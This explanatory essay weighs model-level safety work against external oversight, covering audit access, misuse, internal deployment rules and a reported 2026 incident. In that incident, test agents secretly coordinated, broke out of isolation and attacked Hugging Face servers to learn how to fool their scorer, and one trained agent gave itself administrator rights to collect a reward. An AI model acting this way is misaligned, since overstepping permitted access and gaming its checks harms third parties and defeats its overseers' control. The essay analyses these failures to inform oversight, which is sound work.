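# Can work inside an AI model replace external oversight?

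## What is the difference between working inside a model and overseeing it from outside?

There are two broad approaches to making advanced AI models safe. Work inside the model, or the structural approach, changes or inspects the model's learned numbers, the calculations it runs on each input, or the data it was trained on. External oversight, or the policy-level approach, leaves the model as it is and relies on rules, audits, access limits, monitoring, incident reporting and legal liability. Whether success at the first would make the second unnecessary is an open question, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

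One worry is that a model might help someone make a weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, general-purpose AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to assess how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold novices back.

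Someone working inside the model would first remove the dangerous passages from the training data. After training on the remaining data, they would train the model to refuse weapons requests. They might then search its internal calculations for signs that the dangerous knowledge remained, or retrain a copy to see how easily that knowledge came back.

Someone working from outside would ask who can use the model and what happens when they do. The company could screen questions and answers with a separate filter, keep logs, close suspicious accounts, and reserve its most capable version for vetted laboratories. A government could require tests before release and hold the developer liable for harm.

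When someone copies a model to their own computer, its trained refusals come with it, while the filter and the logs stay on the company's servers. But that person can try to train the refusals away, and the company cannot take the copy back.

### Weights, activations and training

A large AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units called neurons that pass numbers forward. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

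Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 3 over connections with weights of 0.5 and −1. The total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the activation is 0. If the second weight were 0.2, the same inputs would give an activation of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. Large models have billions of weights, which stay fixed once training ends, while activations are recomputed for every input. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

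Training sets a model's weights. The model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect it. Together, these values are called the gradient. The algorithm uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly so that the error shrinks, then repeats the process. In the first stage, pre-training, this process runs on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of material. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, or reward outputs that human raters prefer and penalise the rest.

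The disposition to refuse a weapons request usually comes from this later stage. It exists only in the model's numerical parameters, not as a line of code that someone could look up, so checking for it requires either experiments on the model's behaviour or some method of interpreting the parameters.

### The model, the product and the company

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product, usually called a system, that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and connections to other software. The distinction matters when a regulator has to decide whom to blame. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found the boundary poorly defined. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (its weights) and its architecture, and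 that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. Under that definition, a weapons filter belongs to the system, even if it is itself a small trained network.

Two legal cases show why this distinction matters. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model that then powered it. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures to the product, but these could not undo any effect the data may already have had on the model's weights. In a Chinese case over an app called AlienChat, the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

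An organisation stands behind both the model and the product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against "abstraction error", which means judging one component and applying the verdict to the whole. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and that a model can lead to harm even if it never reaches the public. For example, if a company used a weapons-capable model only in-house, there would be no public product to regulate, but a thief could still steal the weights.

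The earlier paper *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes separate audits at three levels: a governance audit of the company, a model audit after initial training, and continuing application audits of products built on the model.

### Two words with second meanings

"Structural" in "structural approach" refers to the model's internal make-up, but it has a different meaning in "structural risk". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) takes the latter phrase from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who objected that sorting AI dangers into accidents and misuse hides how a technology creates risk by shaping incentives and surroundings. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks more strictly, as harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's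 alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. For example, two companies that each cut testing short for fear of the other create a structural risk, even if neither model has an internal flaw. Rules that bind both companies therefore seem a more promising remedy for structural risk than the structural approach.

In "policy-level approach", "policy" has its everyday meaning of rules and the institutions behind them. The word also has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, where a policy is the mapping from an agent's situation to its action. Sun and colleagues quote a 2024 document from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, that counts such a policy as a kind of AI model. Changing a policy in that sense would mean retraining, which is work inside the model.

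### Where a measure acts, and who stands behind it

People in this debate often treat two questions as one. The first is whether a measure acts on the model's internals or on its surroundings. The second is whether the developer or an outsider carries it out or vouches for it. The answers can vary independently, so there are four combinations.

| | The developer carries it out | An outsider carries it out or vouches for it |
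|---|---|---|
| **On the internals** | Alignment training: the developer trains the model to behave as people intend, for example to refuse weapons requests | An outside white-box audit: independent assessors examine the activations and fine-tune a copy to look for weapons knowledge |
| **On the surroundings** | The developer's own access limits: only vetted customers can use the most capable version | A law: the legislature requires tests and incident reports, and a regulator enforces the duty |

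An outsider who inspects a model's internals is doing both kinds of work. They use the techniques of the structural approach, but they do not work for the company and can tell others what they found.

Arguments about "technical safety versus regulation" usually compare alignment training with a law. The two differboth in what they act on, the model or its surroundings, and in who does the checking, the developer or someone else. If the law works better, either difference might be the reason. Suppose researchers found a way to remove weapons knowledge from a model permanently. The case for restricting access because of that knowledge would be much weaker, but governments and customers would still have only the company's word that it had used the method, and used it on the model it sells.

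*Auditing large language models* describes a trade-off between internal and external auditors. Internal auditors, who report to the company's board, know the organisation but may collude with the people they examine, and managers can ignore their advice when it threatens the business. External auditors ease doubts about self-reporting but often have too little access. Hiring an outsider also does not make the assessment fully independent. Brundage and colleagues observe that when assessors use non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

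### Kinds of access

What an outsider can find depends on what the developer gives them access to. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

With black-box access, an auditor can write inputs, run them and study the outputs, which is enough for standard question sets and hand-written attempts to trick the model into an answer. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings, such as some of the activations or the probabilities from which it picks its next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the model and how people use it, which can include source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the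 results of internal tests.

Outside-the-box access is separate from the levels of access to the model itself, and an auditor can have either without the other. An auditor with only the training data could check whether papers on nerve agents had slipped through the data filter, but could not query the model. With only the weights, an auditor could query the model but would have no training data to check.

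Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" form of white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis through a controlled interface but cannot copy the model's weights. With either this or full white-box access, auditors can follow gradients to find harmful outputs, study the model's mechanisms directly, and fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities. Under their scheme, black-box and ordinary grey-box auditors can do none of these things, which is much of their case for giving auditors more access.

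Other papers define these terms differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for someone who has the logs, prompts and records of tool use but no access to the model's internals, typically a business running another company's model. Its definition of "white-box" includes the training data, which Casper and colleagues class as outside-the-box access. *Auditing large language models* extends "white-box" to facilities, documents and staff. An announcement that auditors had "white-box access" therefore means little unless it lists what they could see and do.

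Sources differ on how to classify access to a model's written reasoning. Many recent models produce a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before they give an answer. Brundage and colleagues classify access to it as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box. Black-box fits Casper and colleagues' definitions better, because the chain of thought is text that the model outputs, and a person can read all of it without seeing any weights or activations. If a model fails a question about a pathogen, this text may help an evaluator tell a refusal from real ignorance. However, reading more of the text will not show whether it matches the model's underlying computation.

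A lack of time can also limit an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate dimension, alongside access to the model and information about it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week.

### What it takes to certify something

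Certifying something means vouching to other people that it is true, which requires more than finding out whether it is. A certificate needs a claim, a standard, evidence and someone accountable for the verdict.

A safety claim has to be specific enough that it could be false. Brundage and colleagues give "We thought about safety before deploying this system" as an example of a claim so trivial that confirming it helps nobody. A better claim would be that a named version of a model, with its filters switched on, gives a novice no material help towards making a nerve agent beyond what a search engine offers. The claim should name the version because developers keep changing models and the software around them, so an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

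The standard defines what counts as passing, including which tests are used, what kind of novice takes part, and how much help is too much. Without a standard, two auditors could reach opposite verdicts from the same results. The evidence is limited to what the auditor's access allowed them to gather, so a certificate based only on black-box queries should claim only what those queries can support.

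The last part is a person or body that stands to lose something if the certificate turns out wrong. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Work inside the model can supply evidence, and may eventually supply the best evidence available. It cannot decide how much risk the public should accept, and a model cannot be sued or lose a professional licence. A developer can vouch for a claim and accept liability for it, but buyers then have to trust the seller. For this reason, formal certification usually relies on external audits.

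To borrow two terms from economics, two safety measures are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Reliably removing weapons knowledge from a model would be a substitute for a filter that blocks weapons questions. A better method of reading activations would be a complement to an outside audit, provided that the auditor has the access to use it.

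## Can a model be safe apart from how it is used?

Removing weapons knowledge from a model makes sense only if a model can be dangerous regardless of who uses it and why. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, models cannot be dangerous in this way. They think most safety questions can't be answered without knowing the setting in which the model will be used, so developers who work on the model alone will achieve little.

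Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into giving away a password or opening a malicious file. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails to a particular person. A criminal might ask for a short note telling an accountant that her project deadline has moved to tonight and that she should follow a link to confirm her figures. Honest managers send emails like this every day. The fraud is in the linked page, and the criminal can add the link after the model has written the text. The model receives the same request from both, so any rule that stops the criminal also stops the manager, and preventing this misuse entirely would require the model to refuse to write emails.

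The criminal in this example has not tricked the model into breaking a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers may one day fix jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its training, but argue that a perfectly trained model would still write the email. They make a similar argument about disinformation. Research they cite found that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did. A propagandist could therefore ask a strictly accurate model to summarise real news stories, then add the misleading framing themselves.

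Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses already catch phishing, whoever wrote it. Companies can also review an account's past activity. An analyst who can see hundreds of queries, and perhaps evidence of an actual attack, has far more information than a model that must judge one request at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor admit, though, that developers disclose too little for anyone to know how well this monitoring works.

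The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and models that exploit flaws in their reward, and they do not fully analyse those cases. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and for copyrighted text a model has memorised.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally included non-consensual intimate images in their list of exceptions. A reader then pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person depicted consented, so it can only refuse all intimate images or none. They removed the example, but added in a footnote that refusing all intimate images is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing all emails is not. A blanket refusal can therefore be the right policy even when a model lacks the context to judge individual requests.

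### When it makes sense to refuse everyone

Cullen O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, published in his personal newsletter, *Jural Networks*. He agrees with much of the original essay but objects to its blanket claim. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the product or the setting around it. The best place depends on the risk, and finding it takes skill.

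A simple calculation shows why the answer varies. Let *p* be the share of people making a certain kind of request who would use the answer to do harm. Let *H* be the average harm that refusing one of them prevents, and *B* the benefit that an honest person loses when the model refuses. If the model cannot tell these people apart, refusing everyone does more good than harm when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

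Suppose, using invented figures, that one email request in 10,000 comes from a fraudster, that refusing the fraudster prevents £1,000 of harm, and that refusing an honest user costs that user £1 of convenience. Refusing every such request would prevent an average of 10 pence of harm per request and cost about £1, so the model should write the email. Now suppose the request is for help with a difficult step in making a pathogen spread more easily. The share of malicious users is still one in 10,000, but refusing one of them prevents an expected £10 million of harm, because there is a small chance of an enormous loss, and refusing an honest user costs £100. Refusing now prevents an average of £1,000 of harm per request and costs about £100, so the model should refuse.

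Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this and still dispute the figure for *H*. They want risk assessments to count only marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a search engine supplies the same instructions, a model's refusal to give them prevents very little harm. So their disagreement with O'Keefe is partly about facts, which differ from one danger to another.

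### Phishing, pathogens and a model with a goal of its own

Phishing is the example that best supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, although AI agents have weakened it somewhat since 2024. An agent is a model that can use software tools as well as write text. If a criminal asks one agent to write the email, build a fake login page and collect the passwords, the agent's input contains evidence of the fraud, and training it to refuse could help. A careful criminal would split the work between several accounts or build the fake page by hand. Training would then stop the careless criminals, and the email scanner would have to catch the emails sent by the rest.

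The two sides are more evenly matched on dangerous biological knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that information on creating pathogens was readily available online. They thought the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or getting infected, and spreading the pathogen. A model might help with these steps, but most of the questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, so it would have to refuse all bioengineering work to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist.

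"To be sure" is a very demanding standard. A safeguard that blocks the most dangerous tenth of the questions can be worth having even if it lets the rest through. The claim that models add little to a web search is also out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can give expert-level laboratory instructions. These instructions directly concern the practical steps that Narayanan and Kapoor considered hard, so *H* has probably risen since 2024, but nobody knows by how much.

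Refusing everyone also does a lot of harm in biology, because the honest users include vaccine researchers. Anthropic observes that the same knowledge of virology can help a researcher design a vaccine or a malicious actor design a deadly pathogen. The company wants to limit this knowledge precisely while keeping it available to trusted users. As a compromise, developers can train a model to explain a sensitive topic in general terms and leave out the practical detail, but a vaccine researcher may need that detail.

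*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) places most requests in a "grey zone", where the harm depends on who is asking and why. It proposes making access depend on that context. A company can check that someone works at a licensed laboratory before opening their account, which a model cannot do from a line of text. Defences can also be further removed from the model. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* gives the example of regulating the laboratories that synthesise viruses, which would obstruct an attacker whether the instructions came from a model or a textbook.

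For biology, there are reasons both to change the model and to control who can use it. Removing the most dangerous knowledge would protect against people who get past identity checks, if that knowledge stays out. Identity checks would let a developer offer more biological knowledge to the people who need it.

The argument from missing context works differently when a model pursues a goal of its own. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its billing software, and the agent switches off a security restriction because training has rewarded it for finishing quickly by any means. The user had no bad intention that the model could have missed. The fault is a tendency in the weights, and people outside the model lack information about it. Here O'Keefe's position is clearly stronger, since training that removed the tendency would fix the cause in every product that used the model.

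The model's surroundings still determine how much damage the tendency can do. An agent without permission to change security settings cannot switch them off. OpenAI added outside monitoring after one of its models pursued misaligned actions in internal use. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, and it can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. That is encouraging, but the test covered failures the company already knew about, and stopping an action does not remove the tendency behind it.

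*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, groups the methods into controls on training data, changes to the weights or internal representations, and guardrails on a deployed system's inputs, outputs and actions. It recommends combining them because each fails in a different way when used alone.

### Sound parts in an unsafe system

Engineers were debating whether a component can be safe by itself long before language models existed. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson set out an influential view that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system and can't be found by examining the parts separately. A valve can be strong or reliable by itself, but its safety depends on the plant around it. In her account, many accidents happen because parts that work correctly interact in ways the designers did not foresee.

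One of her examples is an accident at a chemical plant in England, which the safety engineer Trevor Kletz had described earlier. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that kept the reaction from overheating. The plant's managers had told the programmers that if anything went wrong, the computer should leave everything it controlled as it was and sound an alarm. This instruction was reasonable because it gave the operators time to find the problem.

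One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held all its settings, as the programmers had specified. But it had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low while the reaction heated up. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened as designed, and the contents escaped into the air. A test of the software against its specification would have found no fault, because the specification was wrong for those few minutes of the process.

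Roel Dobbe applied Leveson's approach to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), arguing that the system whose safety matters includes the people and institutions around the software. An accident like the chemical one could happen in a hospital that uses a language model. Suppose the model writes handover notes and, as instructed, leaves out any medicine that has not changed since the day before. If the pharmacy's software treats medicines missing from the notes as cancelled, the patient will miss a dose even though both programs worked as intended.

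McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe the "safety of the intended function", safety engineers' term for whether a system is safe when it works as its designers intended. Earlier practice had concentrated on failures and assumed that a working system was safe. They give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can use. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they come near. The robot's safety therefore has to be assessed separately for each setting.

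A car industry standard lets engineers analyse a part without knowing its final use, but McDermid and colleagues found this hard even for an electric motor. A vehicle might have one motor on each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors at the rear only, and the analysis has to cover every arrangement. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a developer cannot honestly call it "safe" without specifying the uses it is safe for.

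This is a good argument against relying on the model alone, but safety engineering also gives a reason to care about the model itself. Engineers worry about common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at once, perhaps because they share software. If 10,000 products run on one model, a flaw in its weights may appear in all of them, including products whose makers lack the skill to find it. Correcting the flaw once, in the model, takes much less work than having every company build around it.

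Ordinary product regulation reflects this too. A law teacher commenting on the essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that societies regulate how safe planes and medicines are in normal use, although people can misuse them. An aircraft maker has to test its engines, even though a perfect engine cannot prevent a confused crew's mistakes.

### A record of who used the model

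Whether an AI system was used properly can depend on facts other than the model's behaviour. Suppose a clerk at a hospital asks a model to summarise a celebrity's medical file. The summary is accurate, and the model would have given the same one to the patient's doctor. The use is wrong because the clerk had no permission to open the file. To establish what happened, an investigator would need to know who made the request, which file they used, which version of the model processed it, and what the hospital's policy allowed.

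*Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, a July 2026 opinion essay in The Next Web, mainly argues that better training cannot supply the facts about who used a model, on what data and under whose policy, because these depend on the deployment and are not in the weights. Data-protection law already holds organisations responsible for how they use personal data. If a regulator asks a hospital what it did with a file, the hospital cannot answer by saying that it used an aligned model. The need for these facts grows with agents, because every action an agent takes raises the same questions.

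A log written by the model itself would not be enough. The model can record that a user claimed to be a doctor, but only the hospital's login system can confirm the claim. Anyone investigating the model would also have to rely on a log the model wrote. A separate program that records each request as it arrives avoids both problems, however good the model is.

Explanations of how a model works do not replace such records either. Huang and Hooker, who work on risk and statistics, tested a type of chart that insurers use to show how a pricing model treats, for example, a driver's age. The software puts the same age into every customer's record, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other ages. This creates many impossible customers, such as a very young driver with decades of experience. The researchers altered a model to change its behavior only for these unrealistic combinations.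 The chart then looked neutral on age, while the predictions for real customers hardly changed. An inspector with the company's actual decisions about real customers could have found the discrimination that the chart did not show.

The Next Web's essay also makes the stronger claim that a system cannot govern itself. It relies on a 1972 US Air Force study of the "reference monitor", the part of a computer system that decides whether an action may go ahead. To be trustworthy, the monitor must be tamperproof, check every action, and be small enough for people to verify completely. A large language model meets none of these conditions. An attacker can get an agent to misuse its permissions by hiding instructions in a document that the model processes, which is called prompt injection. Nobody can check billions of weights the way an engineer checks a short program.

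The essay therefore proposes a small policy engine outside the model. The model may only propose an action, such as sending a message. The engine checks the proposal against the organisation's policy and the agent's permissions for the task, then allows or blocks it and logs the decision. CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, works on this principle, and according to the essay it is provably secure even when the model inside remains vulnerable.

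This is a strong argument about guarantees, but it does not show that a model cannot follow rules. Most employees follow an expenses policy without being watched, though their company still employs an auditor. Training can likewise make a model disposed to refuse forbidden actions, and that can prevent a great deal of harm even if a determined attacker sometimes gets past it. O'Keefe has since worked on a version of this idea with three co-authors. Their central proposal is that AI agents should refuse to take illegal actions for the people they serve, according to his newsletter as quoted in Reletter's *Jural Networks* listing.

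A policy engine can check whether an agent has permission to email customers, but not whether the email will mislead them, which takes judgement about what the text means. The organisation could have another model judge the email, but that model would fail the 1972 test just as the original did. The engine, like a company's filter, also stops applying when someone copies the model to their own computer. The essay is right that a model should not be the only enforcer of its own rules, or the only source of evidence about whether it kept them, but it is wrong to conclude that enforcement has no place inside the model.

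### Harm from many well-behaved models

Logs and policy engines still deal with one organisation at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a harm that could arise even if every model did what its owner wanted and every owner obeyed the law. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over most of that work, institutions would have less reason to respond to people, and people would have less power to make them respond.

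Suppose a company replaces its accountants with a model because it is cheaper. Its competitors have to do the same or lose business. As this happens in other occupations, wages shrink as a share of the economy, and the government comes to depend on taxes from a few AI companies. Those companies gain influence over the law, while workers can no longer threaten to strike. Each model does its job well, so auditors would find nothing wrong with any of them. Kulveit and co-authors think such changes could reinforce one another until people permanently lose control over their future.

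The main objection is that well-behaved AI would help people prevent this. If everyone had a capable assistant that served their interests, the assistants could warn them early and help them organise. People would still have votes and property, and could tax AI companies or take a stake in them. On this view, people would permanently lose control only if models did not really serve their users or if a small group seized power, and researchers already study both dangers.

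The objection makes the outcome look less inevitable, but people who see it coming may still be unable to prevent it. The accountants' employer may know where the trend leads and still go bankrupt if it alone refuses to automate. Governments have sometimes solved problems of this kind with taxes and common rules, and they could do so again while citizens still have the power to demand it. Kulveit and co-authors argue from how institutions behave and don't measure how far the process has gone, so it is hard to say how likely their outcome is. But avoiding it would still depend on people agreeing how to tax, own and regulate AI, and no developer can settle those questions by training a model.

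## Which failures do laws, audits and access rules miss?

External oversight works only while somebody outside the model knows what it is doing and can still intervene. Sometimes it fails because a law has a gap or a company has not switched on its monitors, and people could fix that. In other cases no law would help, and the only protection left is whatever training has built into the model. The argument for work inside the model is strongest in those cases, so it matters how many there are.

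### When someone else has the weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI withdrew a family of models in July 2026, after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. In its technical report, OpenAI describes shutting down the work that used these models, locking up the weights and removing copies from their original locations. Even on its own systems, the company missed one version at first and did not shut it down until 29 July, nine days after it had linked the attack to its agents.

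If OpenAI had published the weights, or a thief had copied them, OpenAI could not have done any of this to the copies. Someone with a copy can keep running it after the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, because nothing obliges them to install a correction.

Better rules can help before the weights leave the company, by requiring tests before release and good security against theft. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) warns that a model a company keeps for itself may be more capable and valuable than anything it has released, which makes it a target for foreign states. Protecting it takes isolated networks, strict access controls, checks on staff and vetting of suppliers. These precautions cost money and slow the work, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to skimp on them. A law that imposed the same precautions on every company would weaken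 that reason.

After a model's weights leave the developer's control, a government can still prosecute people who misuse them. But the police have to find the culprit first, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to cooperate. No law can recall every copy, so oversight cannot fix this failure even in principle. Only a property of the weights themselves would help, such as an absence of dangerous knowledge or a refusal that survives retraining.

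### Models that never leave the company

Internal deployment poses nearly the opposite problem, because the developer has full control of the model but outsiders may not know it exists. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a working system available only within the organisation that built it. Such a system often has fewer safeguards than a public product. Developers use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change the company's code or start training runs. A model that helps build its successors also affects what the public will later use.

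Kwon and Casper examined how rules enacted or proposed in 2025 treat this kind of use. The position as of January 2026 was:

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What can the regulator learn? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, once a company puts a system into service for its own use | A general description of the company's safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
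| California's SB 53 | Yes, but some duties depend on "extensive" internal use, which the law does not define | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (not yet in force) | Yes, with the same undefined term | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to systems they release | Code, training data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

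Besides unclear scope, Kwon and Casper identify two other gaps. One is that the rules rely on assessments at fixed times or on the company's own judgement that something important has changed. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on internal code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model could be much more capable, yet the company might have reported nothing because each change was minor by the company's own criteria.

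The third gap is a lack of information. When a company sells a product, its users, researchers, journalists and competitors find faults in it. With an internal system, regulators cannot independently establish which models a company has, what they can do, how staff use them, or whether staff follow the company's published safety procedures. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed. California's quarterly summaries partly solve this, but the law does not require companies to provide the supporting evidence or give officials a means of checking it. An employee could expose a false summary if they recognised the problem and were willing to risk their career.

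Legislators could close much of this gap. They could make duties depend on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Officials would then need a way to check what the company says the system does. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Kwon and Casper also discuss continuous records, inspections, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. Companies reasonably fear leaking trade secrets, but nuclear regulators already keep inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing a medicine on people. Oversight does not yet cover internal deployment, but nothing about the technology permanently prevents it from doing so.

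A model that tends to stay within its permissions would keep that tendency in every internal project, including those no regulator knows about. This protection is weaker when a company builds a helpful-only version of the model, because the company has then deliberately trained away some of the safeguards.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit security flaws. The test used a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in which an agent had to use a particular flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the agents in environments it intended to be isolated. It left some safeguards off because it could learn little about a model's ability to attack if the model refused to try.

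About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The rest ran on a version of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cybersecurity filters.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

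METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to find information about the automatic scorer, so that they could fool it. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026), had described the attack as a search for answers to the test, but the agents had already worked out the hidden data. Their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

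Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced, without knowing who was responsible, that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents only on 19 July, after the agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and found a match.

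OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and investigators traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over a shared internal service. They rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the response did not understand at the time that the agents had been working together.

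OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the chains of thought of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI had by then refined its methods with hindsight, and METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards.

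There is good evidence that the model's dispositions failed. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board before the attack began, more than 90% took part. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true, but the agents' written reasoning shows that they were aware of the boundary.

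OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. This sort of tampering became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. On this reading, the July attack was a learned habit on a larger scale, and a better-trained model would not have attacked anyone even with its filters off.

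Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical". The training had therefore produced some disposition to respect boundaries, but it was too weak to rely on.

The evidence that containment and supervision failed is at least as strong. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for its products, and the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports this view, reporting that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Research models will often misbehave, and on this reading OpenAI's mistake was to run one without the usual protections after it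 had already caused trouble.

Both readings are correct, and the hundredfold drop supports both. The product's instructions are text outside the weights, but they work only because the model was trained to follow instructions. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the product's instructions.

However, the supervision failures were all avoidable. The monitors existed, people had seen the agents' activity in May, and someone could have stopped the run on 27 June. The incident is therefore mostly a case of checks that had not yet been applied to the model, and it is weak evidence that they never could be applied.

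These were all OpenAI's own checks, and no outsider helped stop the agents until Hugging Face caught them. The laws on internal deployment might not have helped, because OpenAI was still testing the model and had not deployed it. Quarterly summaries would also have been slow, since only 69 days passed between the agents' first known message, on 12 May, and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. The EU's code of practice does call for risk assessments during development, but companies make these themselves.

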